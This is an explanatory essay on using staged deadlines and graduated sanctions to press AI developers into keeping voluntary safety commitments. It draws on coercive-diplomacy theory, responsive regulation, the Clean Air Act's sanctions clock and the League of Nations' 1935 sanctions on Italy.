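# Staged deadlines and escalating consequences for AI developers slow to adopt agreed safety commitments

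## What a staged deadline consists of

Companies that develop advanced AI models often promise to take particular safety measures by a particular date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, a group of them agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will measure and limit severe risks from its models. Most of these promises are voluntary, and developers differ in how well they keep them. When a developer that signed misses the date and then stops answering letters about it, a government or anyone else who wants it to comply has to decide what to do next, and another reminder will probably fail too.

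A staged deadline is a series of dated demands, each with a stated consequence if the developer misses it. The consequences usually form a graduated sanction, a penalty that starts small and grows for as long as the developer fails to comply. The party applying the pressure is called the sender, and the party under pressure is called the target. People disagree about whether a sender does best to raise the pressure in steps, apply heavy pressure early, or keep the pressure the same and change the terms on offer.

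Most of the theory comes from the study of war and diplomacy, where sender and target are both governments. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, draws a distinction that also applies fairly well to companies. Force can achieve only what the sender can do without the target's cooperation, whereas a threat can get the target to act. A regulator with enough power could seize a developer's computers, but it could not write the developer's safety framework or make its engineers follow it. For that, it needs the developer to choose to comply.

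### The five parts

In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons write that a full ultimatum consists of a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat of punishment for non-compliance. A staged deadline has all of these at every stage. It also needs termination requirements, which state what the target must do to have a measure lifted, and a review date, when the sender must decide whether to tighten, keep or lift it.

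Demands are hard to write clearly. Schelling observes that everyone understands an order to stop, but an order to go back leaves unclear how far, and a call to cooperate has no obvious end point. It also matters whether the sender demands an action or a result. A father who demands better school grades is demanding a result, as is a regulator that tells a developer to make its models safe by June. The target may then try and fail, or succeed without trying, and either way the two sides will argue about it afterwards. If the regulator instead tells the developer to publish a list of the dangerous capabilities it tests for, and the test score at which it would withhold a model, anyone can check whether the developer has done so.

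Even when a demand calls for a deed, a developer can respond by publishing eight pages with nothing definite in them. George and Simons count such evasion among the main risks of an ultimatum. The target accepts only in part or equivocally, and hopes that the sender will settle for less. They also warn that the target may take the threat for a bluff, find acceptance humiliating, or strike first. So a demand needs to state the least that will count as compliance, as well as a date. It should probably also be modest, since they argue that a target resists harder the more the sender asks.

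The consequence has to be one the sender can bear to impose. Schelling argues that a threat meant to prevent an action can be out of all proportion to it, because if the threat works nobody has to carry it out. But when a threat is meant to make the target act, the target often believes it only once the sender has begun to carry it out, and the sender must then keep going until the target gives way. A government whose own departments rely on a developer's model would find a six-month ban on that model hard to sustain. The pressure must also stop when the target complies, or the target gains nothing by complying. A fine for each day of delay meets this condition, but a single large fine does not, because once the developer has paid it there is nothing left to lift. If the sender wants lasting good behaviour, such as following a framework as well as publishing it, it needs a pledge from the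 developer or the ability to restart the pressure.

Senders most easily neglect termination requirements. Schelling notes that they tend to dwell on what will happen to a target that misbehaves and say too little about what would satisfy them. A threat is meant to give the target a choice, and a target that expects punishment whatever it does has none. The target will also want assurance that conceding once will not lead to further demands. Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, includes credible assurances of this kind among the minimum conditions for success, along with potent and believable threats. George and Simons found that clear terms of settlement seemed to be among the most important conditions in the cases they compared.

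AI models change so fast that a framework written for one generation may be inadequate for the next, so a conscientious sender will want to ask for more next year. It can still lift the penalty once the developer has met the original demand, and make any stricter demand separately, with its own deadlines.

The review date has no clear counterpart in these older works, but Schelling supplies a reason for having one. Starting a coercive campaign disturbs the situation, produces surprises, and tempts the sender to change its aims halfway through. The sender can also keep up the pressure for only so long before the burden becomes too great. Fixing a date in advance gives the sender a set time to deal with both problems, so that it doesn't abandon the measure in a bad week or continue it out of habit. An expiry date, or sunset clause, is a stronger device because the measure ends unless the sender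 renews it, whereas a measure with only a review date may continue if the sender fails to make a decision. The drawback of both is that a developer that knows the date may hold out until then, hoping the measure will end.

### Why the demand needs a date

Schelling coined the word compellence for pressure that makes a target do or undo something, as opposed to deterrence, which discourages it from acting. The two differ in who has to act first. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the oncoming driver must then decide whether there will be a collision. A driver who tries to move a parked car by threatening to ram it has a more complicated task, because he must pick up too much speed to stop but still leave the other driver just enough time to pull away.

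A regulator that threatens to fine any developer for releasing an untested model is practising deterrence, and it can announce the rule and wait indefinitely. Threatening to fine a developer for not publishing its framework is compellence, which requires a deadline. Schelling writes that there has to be one, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". Without a date, a developer that has not published can always say that it has not done so yet.

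Slantchev (2014), in a set of lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy*, illustrates the risk of making a demand without a deadline with an example from the Cuban missile crisis. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. In Slantchev's view this was very bad strategy, because the Soviet Union needed only to stall until its missiles were operational. An AI developer can benefit from delay in much the same way, since it can keep training and selling models on its old terms while negotiations continue. A deadline leaves less room for stalling, and Jakobsen adds that it also signals the sender's resolve.

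A deadline should give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can avoid complying, as Schelling observes. *Ultimatum Deadlines* models a related choice, in which a proposer makes an offer and sets its expiry date while the responder keeps searching for something better. Each responder has a shortest acceptable deadline and rejects any offer that expires sooner. A proposer who knows everything the responder knows should set exactly that deadline, while one who is unsure of the responder's situation should allow more time, unless the uncertainty is very large. This result applies only loosely to developers, because a developer cannot turn down a fine the way a responder can turn down an offer. Still, few senders know how many months it takes to write a decent safety framework, which seems a reason to lean towards a longer deadline, at least for the opening demand.

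A public date makes compliance more conspicuous. Schelling points out that nobody can prove a state that never attacks had meant to, but a state that withdraws under threat has visibly submitted, and it may resist for that reason alone. He took this as a reason to sometimes convey demands privately or leave them a little vague, which is in tension with the case for precise termination requirements. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, offers a psychological reason why compellence is hard. People give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain and take bigger risks to avoid one, and compliance usually means giving up something the target already has. A developer that signed a commitment can save face by announcing that it is keeping its own promise. A sender would be wise not to undermine that by boasting that its pressure worked.

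### Four forms of pressure, and where a staged deadline fits

The political scientist Alexander George, co-editor of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, preferred the term coercive diplomacy, by which he meant the use of threats or limited force to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action without war. He reserved it for defensive uses. Levy doubts that the label is much help, since the two sides will rarely agree on which of them is defending, and one can imagine the same quarrel over AI: the sender believes it is upholding an agreement, and the developer believes the sender is imposing something new. George's four variants are useful all the same. In Levy's summary they come to this:

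- In an ultimatum, the sender states a demand, a time limit, and a credible and potent threat.
- In a tacit ultimatum, the sender leaves one or more of those elements implicit.
- In try-and-see, the sender makes a demand with no explicit threat or time limit.
- In the gradual turning of the screw, the sender threatens to increase the pressure gradually instead of in one large jump.

A staged deadline combines the ultimatum with the turning of the screw. As in the turning of the screw, pressure rises in steps that the sender announces at the outset, but each step has a date. The dates matter because the turning of the screw, as George and Simons define it, conveys no sense of urgency. Much of the disagreement about the method is over whether several minor deadlines can create as much urgency as a single major one, which remains an open question.

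George and Simons also remark that when policymakers waver, the "turning of the screw" becomes hard to tell from "try-and-see." This is a danger for staged deadlines, because a sender that announces three penalties, imposes one, and then waits to see what happens has switched to try-and-see without deciding to.

They were wary of the ultimatum because of the risks already mentioned. Later work is more favourable. *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, a book by Tim Sweijs of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, covers 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020 and finds that almost half ended in compliance. But Sweijs defines an ultimatum as threatening violent punishment, which makes it very different from anything a regulator would send to a software company.

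### Why a developer may be slow

Developers miss dates for different reasons, and a schedule that moves one developer may do nothing to another.

Some developers are unable to comply. A small company may employ nobody who knows how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or it may be waiting for an outside tester to become available. Schelling says a threat cannot accomplish anything if the target cannot physically or administratively comply in the time allowed. Evidence of inability is usually concrete, such as drafts, job advertisements, contracts with testers, and requests for a definite number of extra weeks for a definite reason. Even so, excuses are hard to judge from outside. Schelling allowed that a vehicle blocking the road to Berlin might really have broken down, but he also described how states test a commitment with small violations that they can pass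 off as accidents. One check is to grant the extra weeks on condition that the developer delivers part of the work halfway through. A developer that was short of time will probably deliver it, while one that was stalling will probably give a new excuse.

Other developers are waiting for their rivals. Careful testing can delay a release, and a company that does it alone may lose customers to one that does not. Such a developer would comply if its competitors did, and it may say so in heavily conditional statements about a level playing field. The timing of publication is better evidence than these statements. If a developer publishes its framework within days of its main competitor, the framework was probably already written. A sender can test for this directly by proposing that all the late developers publish on the same day.

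Open refusal is the easiest to recognise, because the developer announces it and usually gives reasons, perhaps in court. The sender needs to find out how much the developer has at stake. On the evidence of their cases, George and Simons think coercion is more likely to work when the target believes that the sender cares more about the issue than the target does. A developer that has already given up contracts to keep refusing has shown that it cares a good deal.

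The disengaged developer, which no longer answers or negotiates, is the hardest to understand because its silence fits every other explanation. The employees who made the promise may have left, or the lawyers may have told everyone to say nothing. Schelling warned that coercing a government differs from coercing an individual because changing a few people's minds may not be enough. A large company has the same problem, since the policy team that signed the commitment may have no say over when models are released.

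The sender can investigate a developer's silence by making a very small request, such as asking it to name a person responsible for the commitment within two weeks. Neither lack of capacity nor competition can explain a failure to do this, so continued silence makes disengagement or a concealed refusal much more likely. The sender can also write to someone else, such as the board or a large investor. A reply the next morning would show that the earlier letters had been going to the wrong person.

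None of this sorting will be reliable. George and Simons trace several failures of coercion to leaders who assumed the opponent reasoned as they did, and people who care about AI safety may be especially prone to assume that a silent developer is defying them. A developer can also move from one group to another. If a sender keeps fining a company for missing a date it could not meet, the company may well conclude that answering is pointless.

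### A numerical example

An invented example shows how the size of a penalty and its credibility work together. Suppose that delaying compliance is worth 10, in arbitrary units, to a developer each quarter, and that the sender has announced penalties of 5, 15 and 40 for delay in successive quarters. The developer is not certain that the sender will impose these penalties, so it multiplies each one by the probability that the sender will.

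| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Announced penalty | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Expected penalty at probability 0.9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Expected penalty at probability 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 20 |

If the developer thinks each penalty has a 0.9 probability of being imposed, it delays through the first quarter because the gain of 10 exceeds the expected penalty of 4.5. In the second quarter, the expected penalty rises to 13.5 while the gain from delay is still 10, so the developer complies before the penalty of 15 takes effect. At a probability of 0.5, the expected penalty in the second quarter is only 7.5, so the developer delays until the third. The schedule is the same in both cases, but doubt about whether the sender will enforce it delays compliance by a quarter.

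By the same calculation, the penalty of 15 works only if the developer thinks the chance of its being imposed is above two thirds, and the penalty of 40 only if it thinks the chance is above a quarter. The penalty of 5 is too small to work even if it is certain. These thresholds apply to the developer's own estimate, and it has grounds for a low one. Slantchev points out that a threat burdens the sender only when it fails, because only then does the sender have to carry it out, and by then the sender has a strong reason not to.

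The result differs for each kind of slow developer. A company that was only waiting for its rivals might value delay at 2 instead of 10 once they have complied, and then the penalty of 5 is enough at either probability. A company that refuses on principle, and values delay at 50 a quarter, will go through the whole schedule without complying. One that is unable to comply will pay up to 60 and be no closer to complying. If nobody at a disengaged developer reads the notices, the company will act as if the probability were close to zero, whatever the sender intends.

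For simplicity, the developer in this example weighs one quarter at a time. Looking further ahead would not change its decisions as long as the penalties keep rising, the sender sticks to the schedule, and the developer can comply at once. Its decisions can change if either of the last two assumptions fails. For example, a developer that needs two quarters to do the work, and waits to start until delay costs more than compliance, will still be working when the penalty of 40 comes due.

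Doubts about whether the sender will persist matter even more. Suppose the developer that puts the probability of each penalty at 0.9 also thinks the sender might give up after the second quarter, which would allow the developer four more quarters of delay without penalty, worth 40 in total. By delaying through the second quarter, the developer loses 3.5 on average (an expected penalty of 13.5 less the 10 it gains). A chance of about 9 per cent that the sender will give up is enough to make that delay worthwhile.

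## The case for raising pressure in steps

A developer that expects the sender to give up has good reason to wait. People who favour raising pressure in steps respond that a sender will carry out a small penalty more readily than a large one, and that each penalty it carries out makes the next more believable. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the fullest version of this argument. Much of its evidence comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork among executives and inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes.

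### Why start small

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency is weak when it has only one effective power, such as taking away a television station's licence. Putting a station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only after an extraordinary offence, so the threat has little credibility. Similarly, if the sentence for rape is death, jurors who think that excessive will not convict.

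In the earlier example, a quarter's delay was worth 10 to the developer. If losing its licence would cost it 100, but it puts the chance of that at one in twenty, the expected cost is only 5. A fine of 15 that it thinks is 90 per cent likely has an expected cost of 13.5, so the fine is the stronger threat.

A penalty that is easy to impose may also be easy to absorb, as the first one in that example was. But a first penalty also shows that whoever imposes it keeps to its deadlines. George and Simons mention that in April 1961 President Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms. They think such a small act can have a disproportionate effect if it comes with a credible threat of more. Without that threat, a developer can treat a small first fine as a routine expense.

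Raising pressure in steps also makes stalling less attractive. Enforcement is usually a negotiation. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm often does better by holding out than by complying at once, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. That stops being true if the penalty rises while the firm holds out.

Raising pressure in steps helps the sender distinguish developers that are slow from those that are refusing, which it seldom knows at the outset. Every late developer gets the same letter, and those that had merely neglected the matter comply then or at the first fine. By the third date, only developers that refuse or cannot comply are left, and the sender must still tell these apart using the checks described earlier. Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20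 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible. Those proportions mean little in an industry with a handful of leading companies, where the one evader may be building the most dangerous model. But the industry probably also has a middle group of companies that would comply if their rivals did.

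Gradual treatment also looks fair, and the fieldwork offers the most evidence on this point. Nursing-home managers told Braithwaite that inspectors who assumed the worst demoralised them. Firms that resent an agency also teach one another how to fight it in court. Inspectors learned more when they were friendly. Mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. The safety and policy teams at AI developers include people in much the same position, and a sender that opened with its heaviest penalty might well lose their help. A government deciding whether to join a ban will also want to know whether anyone tried a fine first.

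The last premise is that the heavy penalty at the top makes the light ones work. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over a bank, but hardly ever used them or even prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", and predict that the higher an agency's penalties can go, the more of its work it can do by persuasion. They admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite (2007) argues similarly in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that taxpayers know the authority can coerce them, and that most comply with persuasion and education if they regard it as legitimate.

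### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw these penalties as a pyramid, where each layer's width shows the share of enforcement that happens there. Their example has six layers. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for an AI developer that is late with its safety framework.

| Layer, from the bottom | Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Possible equivalent for a late developer |
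|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | A meeting to settle what is missing |
| 2 | Warning letter | A formal notice with a date |
| 3 | Civil fine | A fine for each day of delay |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | Prosecution for misleading the regulator |
| 5 | Plant shutdown or temporary loss of licence | Suspension of sales of the newest model |
| 6 | Permanent loss of licence | Permanent exclusion from the market |

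The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only when a layer fails, and comes back down when the firm complies. This is a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, retaliates at once, and forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz had already shown that it suits a regulator facing firms that care only about money. Braithwaite reached the same advice after finding that many managers cared about doing right and would stop caring if inspectors treated them as crooks.

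The top layers are meant to stop those whom fines won't persuade. Some regulators told Braithwaite of nursing-home owners who let the government close them down rather than take orders from it. A fine would never have changed those owners' minds, but losing the licence at least stopped them from running a nursing home. The same may be true of a developer that refuses the commitments on principle.

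A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Firms regulate themselves at the base. The second layer is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government ratifies them and punishes breaches. The third is government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top is government rules with automatic punishment. Voluntary safety frameworks belong at the base, and the EU AI Act moves them some way towards the second layer. The threat of moving up gives firms a reason to discipline each other, because one firm's misconduct can bring heavier regulation on all of them. This could work rather well among a few AI companies that watch each other closely.

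The pyramid fits an AI race poorly in other ways. Inspectors return to a nursing home every year or two, so the home has a continuing relationship with them to protect. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a firm that cares only about profit and expects to meet the regulator once, because it has no such relationship. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry may reason the same way, however many times it will meet the regulator afterwards. Closing one nursing home also does little harm to the government, whereas its own departments may depend on a leading developer's model.

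### Graduated sanctions among people who share a resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found small first penalties in communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared these communities with others that had failed, and identified graduated sanctions as one of several features the lasting ones shared. Other users, or officials who answered to them, penalised rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence. In Japanese villages that shared woodland, a guard who caught an offender might demand only some saké, but serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism and finally to banishment.

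Ostrom's explanation is that most people will keep a rule as long as they believe most others are keeping it. A small fine shows the offender that somebody was watching and reassures everyone else. A large fine on a person who broke the rule once, in a bad year, mostly causes resentment.

This is doubtful support for staged deadlines for AI developers. Ostrom described what lasting communities had in common, and other features, such as good monitoring and rules that users could change, might explain their survival. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found her principles well supported overall, but again mostly with evidence from communities of neighbours. A herder who grazes one cow too many gains only a little grass, the pasture recovers, and the neighbours can see the extra cow, but an AI company might gain a lasting lead from a single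 breach, and it trains its models where rivals cannot see. The people most at risk from its failures also had no part in making the rules. The closest similarity is that developers wrote their own commitments, which ought to make it harder for them to call a modest penalty unjust.

### The Clean Air Act's sanctions clock

The United States has used something very like a staged deadline on state governments since 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common air pollutants, and a state with an area over a limit must write a plan to deal with it. McCarthy (1997), in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, a report for Congress, points out that states are penalized for failing to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, not for dirty air alone.

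The sequence runs as follows:

1. EPA formally finds that a state has not submitted a plan, has submitted an inadequate one, or is not carrying out an approved one. This starts the clock.
2. The state has 18 months to correct the problem.
3. If it fails, the first sanction applies. Any company that wants to build or expand a major source of pollution in the area must secure cuts of at least two tonnes for each tonne it will add.
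4. Six months later, the federal government also stops approving most road projects there, with exceptions for safety and public transport.
5. Where the plan is missing or inadequate, EPA must write one itself within two years of the finding.

Congress let EPA choose which sanction came first. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title that contains the Act, both apply together at 18 months if EPA finds a lack of good faith. EPA set the usual order in a rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection of sequence of mandatory sanctions*. The rule is also unusually clear about when sanctions end. If EPA rejected a state's plan and the state submits a better one, EPA suspends the sanctions once it proposes to approve the new plan and provisionally finds the fault corrected. The sanctions return if EPA reverses itself, and they end permanently only when EPA makes a final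 finding that the state has corrected the fault.

By McCarthy's count, EPA started the 18-month sanctions clock 855 times between 1990 and October 1997. States generally submitted acceptable plans in time, and sanctions took effect in 14 cases, fewer than 2 per cent. Only two of those affected highway funds. These figures are impressive, though some clocks were still running in 1997, and some states would no doubt have finished their plans without a threat.

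In six of the 14 cases, the sanction took effect while a government shutdown had closed EPA, and EPA lifted it when the agency reopened. In three of the other eight, EPA lifted the first sanction within three days of the date when the state would have lost road money. It did so three days before that date in St Louis, two days before in the Washington area, and on the day itself in a county in Montana. The second deadline seems to have made either the states or EPA hurry. This is some evidence that a minor deadline can create urgency when a heavier one follows soon after.

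The record since then is more mixed. EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) has 30 entries for clocks that had not ended by 22 May. Sanctions were in force in seven, three were still within the 18 months, and EPA had deferred or stayed the other 20. Both sanctions had applied since 2022 around Hayden, an Arizona town with a copper smelter, and the state still had no acceptable plan for the area. Perhaps the penalties put little pressure on the state because few companies want to build there. EPA deferred sanctions in Sacramento in May 2011 while it considered a proposal to end them, and they were still on hold for part of the region fifteen years later.

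Deadlines are also easier to use with state governments than with AI companies. A state cannot move abroad. The penalty mostly delays its road money, which it can usually recover later; in the 1990s it had four years to claim it. States do compete a little, and McCarthy notes that without sanctions some might relax their standards to attract polluting industries. But air quality does not change much in 18 months, whereas an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, so its deadlines would have to be far shorter.

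### Automatic and discretionary escalation

Under most penalty schemes, an official has to decide to impose each penalty, and on any given day there are reasons to wait. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that once EPA has made its finding, a sanction takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it. Six sanctions could therefore begin while the agency was shut. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. An automatic schedule is one of the few ways to make enforcement more believable without making the penalties heavier.

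Automatic penalties also fall as heavily on a small company that cannot find a tester as on one that is stalling. The good-faith clause partly addresses this by letting EPA treat an evasive state more severely than a struggling one. A regulator could write a similar clause for developers and count several months of unanswered letters as a lack of good faith.

EPA keeps some discretion over these automatic consequences because it controls when the clock starts. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *EPA Threatens to Make California Transfer Highway Funding to Mass Transit Projects*, EPA's administrator wrote to California in September 2019 about more than 130 plans that EPA had never approved, many of them decades old. He threatened to begin rejecting them, which would have started the clocks. The letter came just after the administration moved to take away California's power to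 set its own car emission standards, and the Center suspected the letter was retaliation.

An agency that can choose when to rule on a missed deadline can ignore an escalation plan to avoid a fight with a developer, or enforce it to start one. The remedy is to set a deadline for the ruling too. For example, a regulator might have to rule within 30 days of the developer's deadline on whether the developer has published its framework, with the first penalty following automatically if it has not.

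### If the top rung is not believable

The last step in the Clean Air Act, a federal plan written by EPA, has already failed once. After a federal court ordered it to act, EPA wrote a plan for six California counties that many of the industries it covered considered draconian. The plan took effect on 14 February 1995, and Congress rescinded it on 10 April. McCarthy says that EPA and the states generally consider a federal plan a greater burden than losing road funding, which is one reason EPA has rarely written one.

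Regulators with weak penalties can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study by Keith Hawkins of British water-pollution inspectors, who could threaten only tiny fines. The inspectors instead talked about the shame of appearing in court and presented each stage as the start of an unstoppable process. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where a determined company could expose it in one case. Leading AI developers have enough money to fight such a case.

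Defenders of the pyramid have two replies. The first is that the middle layers can be enough. If daily fines cost a developer more than it gains from delay, it will comply whether or not it believes the threat of a ban. This does little about developers that value delay very highly, the ones the top layer is meant for. The second reply is that a weak regulator can recruit partners. In *responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite recommends that governments too weak to confront a powerful corporation alone use "networked escalation", bringing in more partners at each step instead of imposing heavier penalties. For an AI developer, these partners might be other governments, large customers or investors.

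A more severe final sanction is not always better, either. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite himself gave up the "benign big gun" as a general theory. Research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues had found that nonviolent movements against governments succeed twice as often as armed ones, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. These findings apply to AI regulation only by analogy, but they suggest that a threat can drive away supporters the sender needs.

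### If the regulator never leaves the bottom

The opposite failure, never escalating, is probably more common. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that most regulators already preferred persuasion, and an agency with that preference can cite the pyramid for years without moving up it. Outsiders can't distinguish a "benign big gun" from an agency that would never use its strongest penalties. As a safeguard, Braithwaite proposes giving a third party, such as a union or a citizens' group, a formal role in enforcement, because a regulator left alone with an industry tends to end up taking the industry's side. An automatic schedule is a blunter safeguard against the same problem.

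Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used businesses' accounts of how Australia's competition regulator had treated them to look for the enforcement pyramid in practice. They found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory style, based on listening and repairing harm, was associated with better attitudes but not with better behaviour.

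Tests like this are scarce. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a systematic review that started with more than 1,000 journal articles citing the original book and narrowed them to 30 that could help to answer whether the method works. The studies that Braithwaite lists in its favour include a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, which found that single measures had weak or inconsistent effects and that combinations of measures deterred offending most reliably. This is good evidence for mixing persuasion with punishment, but much weaker evidence for applying them one step at a time, since an agency could combine them from the first day.

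Success may also depend on what firms think of the rule. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the method works where regulators can align the law and people's sense of what is right. If so, a sender is more likely to succeed when it enforces a promise the developer made in public than a requirement the developer never accepted.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) raises the objection that matters most for AI, which is that where a breach could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper layers of the enforcement pyramid because finding out slowly who will comply is too dangerous. The usual reply is that a regulator can choose where to start. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes energy-efficiency regulators who enforced strictly at first, while nobody knew how firms would respond to new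 requirements, and relaxed once they had learned which firms were willing to comply and what each planned to do. Those applying pressure to AI developers could begin at the bottom with a developer whose paperwork is late, and near the top with one about to release a model it has not tested.

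## The case for a short deadline and a heavy first penalty

Some sanctions scholars would routinely start with penalties near the maximum, not only in cases like that of a developer about to release an untested model. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 episodes of economic sanctions and headed one of their recommendations "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". They write that political leaders like to raise pressure gradually because it delays a confrontation and helps to justify force later. But they think whoever imposes sanctions is more likely to avoid that confrontation by starting with the strongest measures.

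The main argument for a short deadline and a heavy first penalty is that delay helps the target. A government under slowly rising sanctions can find other suppliers, make new alliances and rally its own public. In the country imposing them, people tend to welcome sanctions at the start and tire of them later, and coalitions tire soonest because some members never cared much. A minister who proposes a penalty the week after an AI developer breaks a public promise will find plenty of allies, but a year later that minister may have moved to another job.

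In their data, successful sanctions episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. This is weak evidence for speed, as they more or less admit, because senders are reluctant to concede failure and so leave failed sanctions in place. Sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national income in the successes and 1.6 per cent in the failures. That supports heavy penalties, but a sender might reach an equally heavy penalty in steps.

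In *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a CNAS commentary, the political scientist Dursun Peksen also recommends sanctions that do major damage immediately, before the target can adjust. Peksen adds that leaders may give in sooner if sanctions hurt powerful groups close to them. For an AI company, those groups would be its investors and largest customers.

*How to Fix America's Failing Sanctions Policy* (Fishman, 2020) describes how targets adapt to gradual pressure. The United States imposes moderate sanctions, the target gets used to them and finds ways around them, and the United States imposes others. The pressure rises and falls when it was supposed to climb. Fishman, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, attributes this pattern more to hurried compromises between cautious officials than to any strategy. Whoever imposes the penalties can avoid these compromises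 by fixing the whole schedule in advance, but the target can still adapt between dates.

### Iacoviello's three conditions

The economist Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, sets out three conditions that decide whether sanctions work:

1. The sender can hurt the target enough to make a change of policy attractive, and can bear its own losses for longer than the target can hold out.
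2. The target believes that the sender will lift the sanctions if it complies.
3. The target cannot easily replace what it has lost with other markets, suppliers, technologies or sources of finance.

Iacoviello argues that gradual escalation can damage the sender's position because it may suggest weak commitment and gives the target time to develop substitutes. Sudden, comprehensive measures by many countries at once show commitment and close off the alternatives.

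Acting quickly does not help meet the second condition, because a target that expects sanctions to last whatever it does will invest in adapting to them. Iacoviello's example is the American restriction on China's access to advanced chip-making technology. Few people expect the United States to lift it, and China has responded by investing in its own chip industry. A heavy penalty can therefore cause the adaptation it is meant to prevent if the target has no way to get it lifted.

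Russia is the usual modern example of gradual pressure. Western governments added sanctions between the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Iacoviello thinks these steps "vaccinated" Russia against later ones. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, agree that Russia used the time to build an "economic fortress". But they think the early sanctions probably helped dissuade it from advancing further in 2014, when it was not ready for harsher ones. So the mild measures may have had an immediate effect but weakened the later ones. A regulator that only needs a developer to hold back one release for a few months might accept that trade-off.

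### Italy, 1935 to 1936

Iacoviello's most detailed case is the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy, which invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. The League, the forerunner of the United Nations, put the sanctions into force on 18 November. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, League members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to it and buying its goods, and withheld certain materials useful in war, but they kept selling it oil, coal, iron and steel. The League discussed adding these to the sanctions on 2 November, put off the decision, and dropped the idea in January. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an oil embargo again in March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May, and in July the League voted to end the sanctions.

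Italy prepared for an oil embargo that the League never imposed. By Ristuccia's figures, oil prices there rose about 41 per cent between June and November 1935 as the market began to expect an embargo. In October the government took control of oil imports and distribution, and it then kept prices high to reduce consumption. Citizens gave the state their gold wedding rings to build up its reserves. Mussolini also rallied support for the war by blaming the sanctioning countries for the hardship, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. By discussing the embargo for months without acting, the League gave Italy a warning and did it little harm.

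Timing also mattered because sanctions would take months to have their full effect. The League's experts estimated in February 1936 that an oil embargo would need three to three and a half months, even if every country joined. By that estimate, an embargo begun in November would have taken full effect by early March, two months before the capital fell. One begun when Eden proposed it would have come too late. The boycott of Italian goods, which the League did impose, was slower still, and *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that it needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency.

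Historians disagree about whether an oil embargo would have been decisive. Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that one would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week, if the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter are right. But the United States produced two thirds of the world's oil and was not a League member. Strang says that an embargo would have failed because American neutrality law prevented President Roosevelt from joining it and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Ristuccia at first concluded that a League embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), finds that an embargo that also covered fuel oil and oil residues could have succeeded if the United States had merely held its exports at peacetime levels.

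Italy was shipping troops and supplies to East Africa from January 1935, and Ristuccia's earlier paper accepts the general view that it already had enough there to win the war when sanctions began. A target can do much of its adapting before the first deadline, which is awkward for whoever imposes the sanctions.

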